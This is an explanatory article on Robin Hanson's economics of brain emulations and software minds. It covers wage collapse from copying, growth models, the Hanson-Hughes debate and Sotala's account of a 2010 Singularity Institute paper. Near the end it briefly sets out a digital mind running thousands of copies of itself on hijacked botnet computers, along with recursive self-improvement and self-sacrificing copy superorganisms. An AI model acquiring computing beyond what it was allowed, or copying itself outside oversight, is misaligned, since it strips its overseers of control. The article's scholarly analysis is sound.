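# "Economic Implications of Software Minds" (2010) and Robin Hanson's economics of brain emulations

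## Uploads, copying and wages in Hanson's 1994 essay

A brain emulation is software that models a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human being. If somebody did, anyone with the right computer could copy that mind like any other program. Robin Hanson (1994) asked what such copying would do to wages, population and growth in *If Uploads Come First*, which he wrote as a first-year graduate student in economics. He built a growth model with machine intelligence in 1998 and returned to the subject in papers from 2008. In 2010 Kaas, Rayhawk, Salamon and Salamon wrote *Economic Implications of Software Minds* for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A software mind is any mind that runs as a program, whether it began as a brain or as a design for AI. Hanson called emulations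 "uploads" in 1994 and "ems" in his 2016 book about them, *The Age of Em*.

### What an upload is, and why it has to come first

Hanson describes making an upload in two steps. Scientists first learn what states each small unit of the brain can have and how its state changes with the signals it receives. These units may turn out to be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Scientists then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to the world as the original brain did, even if nobody knows why it thinks. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as she knows its language. He also told Horgan, in an interview in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that it is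 enough to know how each type of cell processes signals.

For Hanson's purposes, an emulation must do more than imitate the original person convincingly, because an employer wants a worker who can handle situations the original never faced. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or lack it, for the same reasons as the original.

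In his title, Hanson supposes that uploads arrive before anyone can write human-level AI from scratch. After nine years in AI research, he had the impression that designing intelligence is one of the hardest tasks people face, though he granted that many AI researchers disagreed. The order matters because it affects the value of human work. Without human-level AI, production will still depend heavily on human brains even if computers beat people at many tasks, so most people will keep working however rich they become.

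Hanson rests this on a standard model, which he describes in a footnote. A person's satisfaction is a product of powers of leisure and consumption, and output is a product of powers of labour and capital. Written out, a person with wage w and other income m chooses the share of time l to spend on leisure so as to maximise l^a × c^b, where a and b are fixed weights and consumption c is w(1 − l) + m. The answer, up to a maximum of 1, is

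l = a/(a + b) × (1 + m/w)

The wage does not affect how many hours someone with no other income works, even if it rises tenfold. Someone whose other income is large enough relative to the wage does not work at all. Hanson likens having loyal human-level AIs to "owning a hundred human slaves, each as skilled as yourself", which would leave hardly any reason to work.

That order of events now looks unlikely. Zanichelli and colleagues describe worm models that reproduce particular behaviours and fruit-fly models that reproduce known circuit dynamics, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Hanson expected early attempts to fail on details like the hormonal regulation of emotions, and most models still leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*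 (2026) argues that human-level AI will probably arrive within five to ten years, well before any human emulation, and that even then an emulation would take about another year. Most of the wage argument requires only copying, but the claim that human labour stays scarce until uploads arrive depends on the order of events.

### From one copy to a fall in wages

Hanson begins with ordinary families. For a few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population. He doesn't think this has to last. If children take their values from their parents, people who want very large families should eventually make up most of the population. He cites the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. But this shift takes many generations, and the economy changes faster.

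A copy of a trained adult needs no childhood or schooling, so uploads could multiply as fast as factories can build hardware for them and someone will pay for it. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which cites Hanson for the economics, says an upload population could double in days or less. Income per head can't keep up with that. Under this Malthusian argument, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, when workers multiply faster than wealth, wages fall towards subsistence, the pay that just covers a worker's upkeep. For an upload, upkeep is mainly hardware, power and cooling.

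Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who has no feelings either way about there being more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her spouse, job and possessions, while the copy will start from scratch. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living on what it can earn, and might agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware.

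Suppose, for illustration, that contract lawyers earn 100 a day and that a copy of an upload needs 20 for hardware, 10 for its loan and 5 for itself. It can accept any wage of 35 or more. At 100, the first copy earns 65 more than it needs, so lenders will finance more copies. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage. A human lawyer who can't live on less than 60 leaves the trade when the wage falls below that. Copying continues until the wage is near 35, because below that a new copy would not consider its life worthwhile. If another capable upload would accept 2 for itself instead of 5, the wage falls to 32, and that upload's copies take the work.

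Most uploads' preferences therefore hardly matter. Wages fall toward the lowest level that any one capable upload will accept, and Hanson's argument requires only that there be too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep pay up. In the end there are more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of one woman, and many of the earlier lawyers have lost their jobs.

Hanson does mention things that could slow the fall in wages. Early uploads lack good bodies, so janitors should be safe for longer than programmers. Copies of one mind think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades. People learn most of a job from co-workers, so a labour market needs time to absorb newcomers, and where no upload knows the trade, lenders must first pay for the training. He gives only a few lines to the possibility that a family of copies could stop the fall altogether. A family that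 has paid for expensive training may limit its own numbers to keep its price up, much as software firms charge far more than the cost of one extra copy. With no rival, the lawyer's family could hold the wage just under 60, low enough to keep humans out, and never let it fall near 35. The argument therefore requires competing families in each trade.

The fall in wages also depends on cheap computers, since the 20 for hardware could be 20,000. Hanson's illustrations assume that a brain model runs at normal speed on 10^15 instructions per second. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, after allowing for several savings, and enough memory to fill 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. No contract lawyer earns enough to pay for that. On those figures, the first uploads would threaten hardly anyone's wages, and wages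 would start to fall only once the hardware cost less than a human salary.

### Which uploads multiply

Hanson describes two limits that could stop wages from falling. The first is a limit of values, reached when almost no capable upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. The second is a subsistence limit, reached when living on less would make an upload so much less productive that she couldn't earn enough to pay for even that poorer life.

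Hanson expects wages to keep falling toward subsistence, even though few productive people today would work for so little, because the uploads who accept low pay are the ones who multiply. As wages drop, a growing share of the population descends from people who "value life even when life is hard". A copy also inherits its original's values far more exactly than a child inherits a parent's. Lenders speed up this selection by seeking out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who are the best credit risks. Someone might go further and reshape an upload with the equivalent of drugs or torture, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it worked. Hanson doesn't advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

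Hanson thinks the process selects for the highest long-run return, not for poverty as such, because money buys copies. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves end up with a shrinking share of wealth. Those who copy themselves wildly for companionship become numerous for a while, then fall behind in both numbers and wealth. The winning lineages would treat copies, training and leisure as investments and spend on each only what pays, so they would rest only when it improved their work.

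Attitudes to death would shift in the same way. A copy might have a small chance of making a large profit, but otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would consider that death and refuse to make such a copy. Others would compare it to forgetting a party because they were too drunk, since the original would lose only the copy's experiences. Hanson expects the second group to prevail. Children would also be at a disadvantage, because raising one takes decades, while a copied adult can start work immediately.

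Bostrom follows the same reasoning to a bleaker conclusion. In his "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the fittest are those who do nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", and humour, love, art and play disappear because they no longer give an advantage. Under Hanson's rule, any of these that make a worker more productive could survive, but neither man had evidence about how many would.

### Who gains when wages fall

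Hanson nevertheless argues that the change could leave almost everyone better off. He uses "total wealth" to mean the market value of all capital, including land, shares and people's ability to earn. More workers make land, machines and companies more productive, so total wealth rises while hourly wages fall.

The model in Hanson's footnote can show who gains and who loses. Suppose labour and capital each receive half of output, capital stays fixed, and uploads quadruple the number of workers. These numbers are again invented, and they ignore the cost of the uploads' hardware. Output doubles, the wage halves, and the return on capital doubles. A person who had 50 from work and 50 from investments now has 25 and 100, a 25% gain. A person who had 90 from work and 10 from investments drops from 100 to 65. Anyone who got more than two-thirds of their income from work loses, which includes most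 people.

Hanson says a person could stop working and keep getting richer if most ordinary humans held about the same mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and if a large part of upload wages went to repaying those loans. People would also need some way to swap part of their future wages for shares in a fund. Courts would have to enforce the loans, and lenders would need to be free to refuse a whole copy family after one member defaults on purpose, or to lend to the family as a unit. The much-copied uploads would each be poorer, but in his view they would have chosen that, as parents choose children over a life of leisure.

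Hanson also saw that people might fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix it. In a much later blog post, *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he notes that most people own little besides their ability to earn, and he proposes a form of insurance. A seller splits an index fund into two claims. One pays only if labour-force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, and the other pays only if that doesn't happen. Workers buy the first claim and investors buy the second. Hanson prices cover against a 1% yearly risk of losing a $30,000 job at about $300 a year. That equals the expected loss of one year's pay, and replacing a lifetime of wages would cost many times more. He admits that he has yet to persuade anyone to set the scheme up.

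### Tax, bans and delay

If voters insist on action, Hanson wants politicians to tax uploads and their copies and give the proceeds to the people who would otherwise lose. Wealth would then grow more slowly than with untaxed uploads but faster than without uploads. A ban would give up that extra growth and probably fail, since some other country would develop uploads or people would run them in secret. He admits that, counted per copy, the tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. He also warns against taxing uploads especially heavily or treating them as property, because segregated and exploited groups are the ones that revolt.

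Hanson argues against delaying uploads because computers would keep improving while politicians held the technology back. The later the first uploads arrived, the faster they would run and the more cheaply they could be copied. Copies of the first few dozen people uploaded could then fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance to compete, and the shock would be more sudden. He concludes that speeding the technology up would be fairer. His argument holds only if people waste the extra time. A society that used a delay to spread share ownership would meet his own condition for a good outcome, and he doesn't weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of delay.

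### Hughes's objection

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the essay in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, calling Hanson's future a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied on a mailing list in 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* printed the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007). Hughes thought the forecast was smart but objected to the politics he found in it. Although he owned mutual funds, he felt that unaccountable elites would decide his future and would not mind mass poverty. Selection for uploads who accept low pay looked to him like social Darwinism, because it would remove anyone who might want a union or a minimum wage. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, limits on copying, rules reserving perhaps 30% of an upload's processor time for its own enrichment, and strong regulation to slow the transition.

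Hanson answered that he had described a baseline and had not recommended it. Economists usually model a lightly regulated case first and then add policies. He also repeatedly asked Hughes whom the redistribution should help. Much-copied uploads are the poorest group per head but the richest per copy family. Humans have far higher incomes than uploads but need far more to survive. The uploads that a limit on copying would prevent from existing are arguably the poorest of all. Hughes replied that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", whatever the categories, and later conceded that the question of copy families was serious and that he couldn't answer it.

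Hanson's strongest point was that a minimum wage for uploads would be hard to enforce. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload who needs 10,000 workers can hire them for $1,000,000 a year, or secretly make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies won't complain to the authorities. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer able to run an upload efficiently, in every country, because a single region with unregulated wages would undo the rule. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages to more than about ten times the unregulated level. Hughes accepted that enforcement would take global governance ("Here we agree") and thought such governance worth having. Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in a paper that Hughes recommended as more careful than his own attack.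 Bostrom argued that only a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, could protect ways of life that competition would otherwise eliminate.

The policy dispute rested on a moral disagreement that no economic model will settle. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so a limit on copying wrongs nobody. Hanson leaned towards also counting people who might exist, and thought it good to create a life worth living. On that view, a policy that raises wages by preventing billions of such lives causes a very large loss, though he said it need not be decisive.

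Hanson and Hughes disagreed about whether the essay was advocacy, and each had a point. The wage argument is a forecast, and Hanson did propose a redistributive tax, as he repeatedly reminded Hughes. But he also ended the essay by urging researchers to speed up uploading and reformers to encourage acceptance of it. Hughes eventually took Hanson's word that the purpose was mainly academic, but remained sceptical.

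In his closing remarks to the debate, Hanson explained why the essay was so informal. He wrote it for a general audience over the Christmas break of 1993 and never tried to publish it in an economics journal. A few years later he attempted some formal modelling but found that economists had little interest. He was advised that more such work would hurt his career, so he worked on other subjects until he had tenure.

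## Hanson's growth model and the papers of 2008

Economists ignored Hanson's formal model of growth. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) told a futurist mailing list that he had worked out what "uploads or AIs" would do to growth, wages and population. The model assumes only that machines can do human work at some price, so it covers any software mind, whereas his 1994 essay depended on uploads arriving before human-level AI.

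### The production function

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes the Solow-Swan model, the standard textbook model of growth, and changes as little of it as he can. Output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here Y is the rate of output, A the general level of technology, L labour and M ordinary computers. K is all other capital, from factories and roads to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by about α%. Hanson splits labour into H, human labour, and U, the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people, so L = H + U. Machine minds substitute for people because H and U are added, while ordinary computers complement both kinds of worker because M multiplies L.

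People either consume output or turn it into new capital:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

C is consumption, a prime marks a rate of change, and P is the price of computers, which is the same whether they run ordinary software or a mind.

This is an exogenous growth model, in which technology improves at a rate set outside the model. Hanson fixes the paths of A, P and the human population in advance. He also assumes that capital never wears out and takes no time to build, and that the exponents sum to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. The interest rate is constant when growth is steady. Investors move their money until every kind of capital earns the same return, and workers earn their marginal product, which is what one more unit of labour adds to output.

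### Why wages rise and then fall

As long as computers are too expensive for anyone to build machine minds, the wage is αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person. Cheaper computers raise output, and therefore wages.

An investor who buys a computer must earn interest on the money and make up for the machine's falling price. In Hanson's notation, the computer must earn (I − ln′P)P a year, where P is its price, I is the interest rate, and ln′P is the growth rate of the price, which is negative when prices fall. At 5% interest, a computer that costs 100 and loses value at 35% a year must earn 40 a year. Machine minds become worth building once the wage reaches that figure. Investors then keep adding them until the wage equals what a computer must earn, which falls in proportion to P. If computer prices halve every two years, so do wages, for humans and machines alike. Whoever pays for a new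 mind recovers the money from its wages, either as its owner or as its lender, like the contract lawyer's backers.

In this simple version the switch is abrupt. Hanson's second version ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers do the jobs where that advantage is smallest, humans do the rest, and computers take over more jobs as they get cheaper. The human wage is then proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that humans still hold. Early on, losing a few per cent of jobs lowers wages less than growth raises them. Later the losses can outweigh the gains from growth. In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows 22% a year. Computers then go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.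 Output per person more than doubles, but the human share of jobs falls to a third of what it was, so by his equations the wage ends up about a quarter lower.

Wages can keep rising if the human advantage in the last few jobs is unlimited and grows fast enough along the line, or if rich people insist on being served by humans. A third version of the model, which separates hardware, software and education, gives the same results.

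### How fast the economy grows

Writing ln′ for a growth rate, Hanson derives

ln′Y = (ln′A + α̃ ln′H − γ̃ ln′P) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Before machine minds, α̃ is α and γ̃ is γ. Afterwards, α̃ is zero and γ̃ is α + γ, because computers now do what labour did. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that the human population grows 1.5% a year, general technology grows 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Output then grows 4.3% a year without machine minds, doubling every 16 years, and 45% a year with them, doubling every 18 months. If he raises the exponents by a fifth and adjusts technology to keep the starting growth rate about the same, output with machine minds doubles in under six months.

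Nearly all of that jump depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. With a constant computer price, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%, after the transition, the same as before it. Copying matters because it allows falling computer prices to affect the whole labour force, whereas before they affected only a small part of the economy.

In a simpler case with invented numbers, total spending on hardware for minds grows 40% a year while the price of that hardware halves every two years. After one year the price is 0.707 of what it was, so the hardware cost per mind has fallen by about 29% and the number of minds has grown by about 98% (1.40 / 0.707 = 1.98). If competition keeps pay close to cost, the minds earn more in total but less individually. As in the 1994 essay, humans can still get richer if they keep their share of the capital.

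### What Hanson means by "conservative"

Hanson calls these estimates conservative mainly because his model assumes that technology improves no faster when the economy speeds up. He also assumes strongly diminishing returns, whereas growth theorists often assume constant or increasing ones. He made these choices so that nobody could blame the dramatic results on a peculiarity of the model. But he also assumes that factories take no time to build, nothing wears out, and computer prices keep halving forever, all of which favour fast growth.

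He tries one endogenous version, in which technology improves with experience. A rises with all the output produced so far, raised to a power φ, and P falls with accumulated computer use, raised to a power ψ. The growth rate becomes

ln′Y = α̃ ln′H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

With φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, the economy again doubles every 16 years before machine minds. If computers then take over a small share of human work, lowering α̃ from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls to 13 months. The same change in the exogenous version shortens it only to 14 years. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without end.

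This is hard to treat as a forecast because so much depends on the third decimal place. The sensitivity comes from the term 1 − ψ, which equals 0.11, so the effect of any work that passes to computers is multiplied by about nine. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* makes the same criticism of more recent models, in which diminishing returns set in just below a threshold and output goes to infinity just above it.

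### "Economics of Brain Emulations"

Hanson published two pieces on the subject in 2008, and their similar titles are easy to confuse. According to his publication list, "Economics of the Singularity" appeared in the June 2008 issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and "Economics of Brain Emulations" appeared that December. The second is a short chapter in Healey and Rayner's *Unnatural selection*, a book that grew out of a 2006 conference in Oxford. Many citations date the chapter to 2009 because the book carries that date.

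In the abstract of *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) argues that technologists may foresee a particular technology in some detail but then use "amateur intuitions about the social world" to predict its effects, so they find it hard to tell which technologies will matter most. He had simply applied economics to uploads in 1994, but here he gives a reason for doing so. He also criticizes his own profession in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, because economists who look more than a few years ahead almost always ignore specific technologies and think about aggregate trends.

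### "Economics of the Singularity"

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson illustrates the 1998 model with a landscape of tasks. The land is higher where people have a greater advantage over machines, and an ocean rises as machines improve. For centuries the water has covered a little land at a time and made the remaining land more valuable. Brain emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, so the landscape has a wide plateau at that height. Once the water reaches the plateau, a small further rise floods nearly all of it.

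He gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. First, factories can make workers faster than families can raise them, which he thinks could double or quadruple growth rates. Second, the cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. Third, a larger computer industry would improve computers faster. None of these reasons requires machines to get smarter. Believers in an intelligence explosion, by contrast, expect machine ability to grow rapidly because machines improve the design of machines. Hanson argued the point with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute later that year.

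The article also makes a separate argument from history. The human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over 2 million years of hunting and gathering. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Hanson reasons that a third jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling yearly within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

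These figures come from a statistical model. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output, and he revised the work in 2000. His preferred fit combines three exponential curves and allows each transition between them to be sharp or gradual.

| Era | Doubling time in the 2008 article | Doubling time in the preferred fit |
|---|---|---|
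| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 900 years | 909 years |
| Industry | about 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if there is one | a week to a month | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years because, in the fit, the Industrial Revolution is still unfinished and the economy has not yet reached its full new speed. Hanson's article gives a week and a month, but 15 years divided by 250 and by 60 is about three weeks and three months. He may have started from 6.3 years instead, which gives nine days and about five weeks, much closer to the printed figures.

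### Extrapolating from two transitions

Only two such jumps have happened in human history, which is the obvious weakness of the argument. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, asks why anyone should assume that they begin a series, let alone one that follows a simple formula. Ege Erdil replied that assuming today's growth rate will last is no safer, and that any forecast needs some model. That is true, but it is a reason to be unsure about future growth, not to expect a doubling time of weeks.

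The evidence for the hunting era is also thin. Hanson relies on population because nobody can measure output that far back, and he uses just two estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. Genetic evidence is compatible with steady growth over that time but doesn't show it. Hanson also adds an earlier era, in which animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, but he concedes that brain growth isn't directly comparable with economic output.

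A curve without distinct eras also fits the same history. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) models growth that speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger, and the farming and industrial revolutions appear as small ripples on his graph. Taken literally, his median estimate has output going to infinity in 2047, which he reads as a sign that growth may be less stable than it looks. Hanson had tried a simple curve of this kind and found an average error of 10%, against 1.7% for his preferred fit, but the preferred fit has more free parameters. If Roodman's picture is right, growth could still accelerate enormously, but there would be no typical jump from which to calculate the next doubling time. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight such long-run trends deserve.

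Hanson tested his method by using only data up to 1900. A version with four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold because it put the changeover to industry 40 years too late, and he concluded that timing is harder to estimate than growth rates. However, industry was already well under way by 1900, so the test does little to show whether anyone could foresee a new era before it starts.

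His projections also changed a lot. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. A few months later, in the growth-model paper, he cited a median projection of one to two years, starting around 2025, as evidence that his 18-month result wasn't absurd. No such jump came in 2025, though he had warned that the uncertainty was large. By the 2000 revision, his preferred estimate was about two weeks, so the historical argument no longer matched the model it had supported.

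Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that "we would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue", but he also thought it foolish to ignore them. Yudkowsky raised a related objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He argued that someone else could group the Singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have never come true, and get the opposite forecast. He called this "reference class tennis". Hanson replied in the comments that his case had always consisted of much more than a projection from the last three jumps. That is true, since the 1998 model is an independent argument for faster growth, but with its main numbers the model supports a doubling time of 18 months, not weeks.

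### Inputs that nobody can copy

In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson explains that food limited foragers, good land limited farmers, and the supply of skilled workers limits industry. Emulations remove that last limit because they can be copied, but his history suggests that something else may then run short. He grants that land and raw materials on Earth will eventually run out, but thinks emulations have "enormous room to grow" first, partly because they don't depend on biological resources.

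He doesn't say how much room there is, and fast growth would use it up quickly. An economy that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after a year and 17 million times larger after two. Hanson had accepted in the growth-modes paper that such an economy would probably reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. Roodman raises the worse possibility that growth destroys an input it depends on, such as natural resources, and output collapses.

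The scarce input could also be people. Hanson considers jobs that only humans can do, perhaps because customers value being served by a real person. If α̃ falls only to 0.05, not to zero, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise along with output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is far less optimistic about partial automation. It argues that essential tasks that still need humans limit long-run growth, and that a tenfold acceleration is possible only with full automation.

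Hanson's milder result comes partly from the form of his production function. It multiplies inputs together, so enough of one can always make up for a shortage of another, and a scarce input slows growth without capping output. If every product instead needed an hour of human attention that nothing could replace, output couldn't grow faster than the supply of human hours, however many minds the factories produced.

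## The Singularity Institute's 2010 paper on software minds

Two years after Hanson's article in *IEEE Spectrum*, the Singularity Institute published its own paper on the economics of minds that run as programs. *Economic Implications of Software Minds*, by Steven Kaas, Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Peter Salamon, is dated 10 August 2010. MIRI lists it and four of the institute's other papers in the proceedings of the 2010 European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. The conference met in Munich in October, and its sessions covered the technological singularity, according to *ECAP10* (2010).

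Anna Salamon had joined the institute's research staff by 2009, and Kaas and Rayhawk wrote other papers with her there, including one on catastrophic risks from AI. Peter Salamon may be the San Diego State University mathematician of that name, whose *Curriculum Vita* lists a doctorate in chemical physics. Everything below about the 2010 paper comes from MIRI's catalogue and a survey that cites the paper, not from its text.

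### Uploads or any digital mind

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) classes Hanson's 1994 essay and 2008 article as economic work on uploads. He describes the paper by Kaas and colleagues, and a forthcoming one by Hanson, as covering digital minds that can be copied more generally. By a digital mind he means any mind that runs on a computer. It can be an upload or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which programmers design and which may think nothing like a person.

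Sotala was a research associate of the institute and thanked Anna Salamon for her feedback, so he was well placed to describe her paper correctly. But he gives it only half a sentence and doesn't report how it defines a software mind, what model or figures it uses, what it concludes, or which of Hanson's works it cites.

The Hanson paper that Sotala's 2012 bibliography lists as "forthcoming" in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* is *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the growth model that Hanson announced to a mailing list in 1998. Hanson had therefore gone beyond uploads twelve years before the institute's paper, whose wider scope sets it apart from *If Uploads Come First* but not from Hanson's work as a whole. Even the 2008 article, which Sotala groups with work on uploads, opens with human-level machine intelligence of any kind.

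Sotala's description allows a comparison between the 2010 paper and Hanson's work only on scope. The institute's other writings from those years show how its researchers thought about wages, growth and the fate of humans, though Kaas and colleagues may not have shared those views.

### Wages when the worker is designed

In Hanson's 1994 essay, wages fall to the lowest level that any one capable upload will accept, so lenders look for people with unusual values. The designers of an AGI could skip this search because, as Sotala points out, they might never build boredom into it. For uploads he describes two clumsier remedies, both from Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute. An employer could save a copy of a worker while she is rested and keen, delete the running version when it tires, and start again from the saved copy. Or someone could edit the tiredness out of her brain state.

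A designed mind might also need much less hardware than an upload, which has to reproduce whatever the brain does. Sotala cites an estimate of 10^18 to 10^25 floating-point operations per second to run an upload in real time, and estimates of 10^11 and 10^14 for an AGI, which can use any method that works. The AGI estimates date from the late 1990s and are little more than guesses, but even the higher one is a ten-thousandth of the lowest upload estimate.

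In the earlier example of the contract lawyer, a copy needed 20 for hardware, 10 for its loan and 5 for itself. A program that did her job on a tenth of the hardware, with the same loan and no need to spend anything on itself, could work for 12. Her copies would then lose their jobs, as the human lawyers had.

Sotala also works out how many copies a mind could make of itself on stolen computers. The volunteer project Folding@home got about 10^15 operations per second from 290,000 home computers. The largest network of hacked computers he cites had 350,000 machines. If each machine were a hundred times more powerful, a network that size would supply about 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second. A mind that needs 10^13 operations per second could run 12,000 copies of itself on that network, but the network couldn't run a single upload at normal speed, even on the lowest of the upload estimates.

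Otherwise Sotala follows Hanson's wage argument. He compares the cost of copying a software mind with the cost of raising a child, who he says takes two or three decades to become productive and costs an American family between $216,000 and $252,000 over the first 18 years.

Sotala adds that digital minds might copy skills without copying whole workers. If a skill can be separated from the rest of a mind, one mind could learn it and send it to all the others. Hanson had expected the cost of training to slow the fall in wages. Transferable skills would make that cost much smaller, but Sotala doesn't claim that skills will be that easy to separate.

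Ownership may matter more than any of this. Hanson's lawyer is a person who borrows money, repays it and keeps what is left. Sotala notes that the law might treat an upload as the same person as before, whereas a company or individual could own an AGI and keep everything it earned. People who live on wages lose in both cases, but uploaded copies keep some of the gain, while all of the gain from AGIs could go to their owners. Who holds shares in the companies that own AGIs therefore matters even more than share ownership did in the 1994 essay.

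### Growth across the economy or inside one project

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about growth. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities. Hanson expected advances to come from many firms that trade with and learn from one another, so growth would speed up across the whole economy and no project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought one project's AI might improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind.

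The Malthusian wage argument applies only if Hanson is right that software minds would compete. Wages fall to subsistence because lenders and copy families compete. If a single AI did all the work, nobody would bid against it, and its owner or the AI itself would set its pay.

Sotala describes two ways digital minds could speed up their own progress. In a "speed explosion", digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and finish the next generation sooner because they now think faster. This continues until something else limits the pace, such as the time needed to build the machines. In recursive self-improvement, a mind improves its own program, and the improved mind then finds improvements that the earlier one missed. The main version of Hanson's 1998 model includes neither process.

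Better programs can matter as much as better computers. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43 million times between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. In Hanson's model, gains of this kind would have the same effect as cheaper computers. If better software made the cost of computing halve every year instead of every two years, output would double in about ten months instead of 18, using his main numbers. That is much faster, but still steady growth across a whole economy. One benchmark is also weak evidence about how quickly anyone could improve a mind.

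Hanson explained differently why growth speeds up. In a passage from the 2008 article that Econlib (2008) quoted, he describes two opposing forces in every era. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more innovations, which speeds it up. On this account, the size of the economy produces faster progress, so a small project working alone would be at a disadvantage.

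The kind of hardware available also affects the dispute. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a program can run in parallel (f = 0.9), a thousand processors make it slightly less than ten times faster. If a mind fits on one processor, the same thousand could run a thousand copies of it. Sotala notes that recent gains in computing have come increasingly from parallel hardware. If that continues, it helps copying, which is Hanson's mechanism, more than a speed explosion. But Sotala thinks extra processors might also make a single mind more intelligent, for example by giving it something like a larger working memory.

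Yudkowsky's scenario also requires intelligence to be fairly easy to improve, and much of his debate with Hanson depends on whether it is. Anna Salamon and Rayhawk, two of the four people who wrote the 2010 paper, treated that question as open in *How Intelligible Is Intelligence?*, another of the Munich papers, which they wrote with a third author. As Sotala explains it, general intelligence might have a compact theory, like relativity, or it might be a "swiss army knife" of special tricks. If it is a collection of tricks, progress could be slow, and one project would find it harder to pull ahead.

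Sotala also answers Bach (2010), who argued that companies, churches and governments are already agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would merely give them more power. Sotala replies that an organisation can do more things at once by hiring people, but it can't make them think faster. Large organisations also become less efficient, and small interest groups inside them can divert them from their original goals. A group of identical copies might have none of these problems.

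### Copies that act as one

In Hanson's model, copies of an emulation compete for work with each other and with everyone else. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) argues that evolutionary pressures would favour copies that cooperate. Shulman's superorganism is a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He had presented the idea in January 2010 at an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, where he compared such groups to social insects and applied the argument to intelligent software in general, whereas the paper deals only with emulations.

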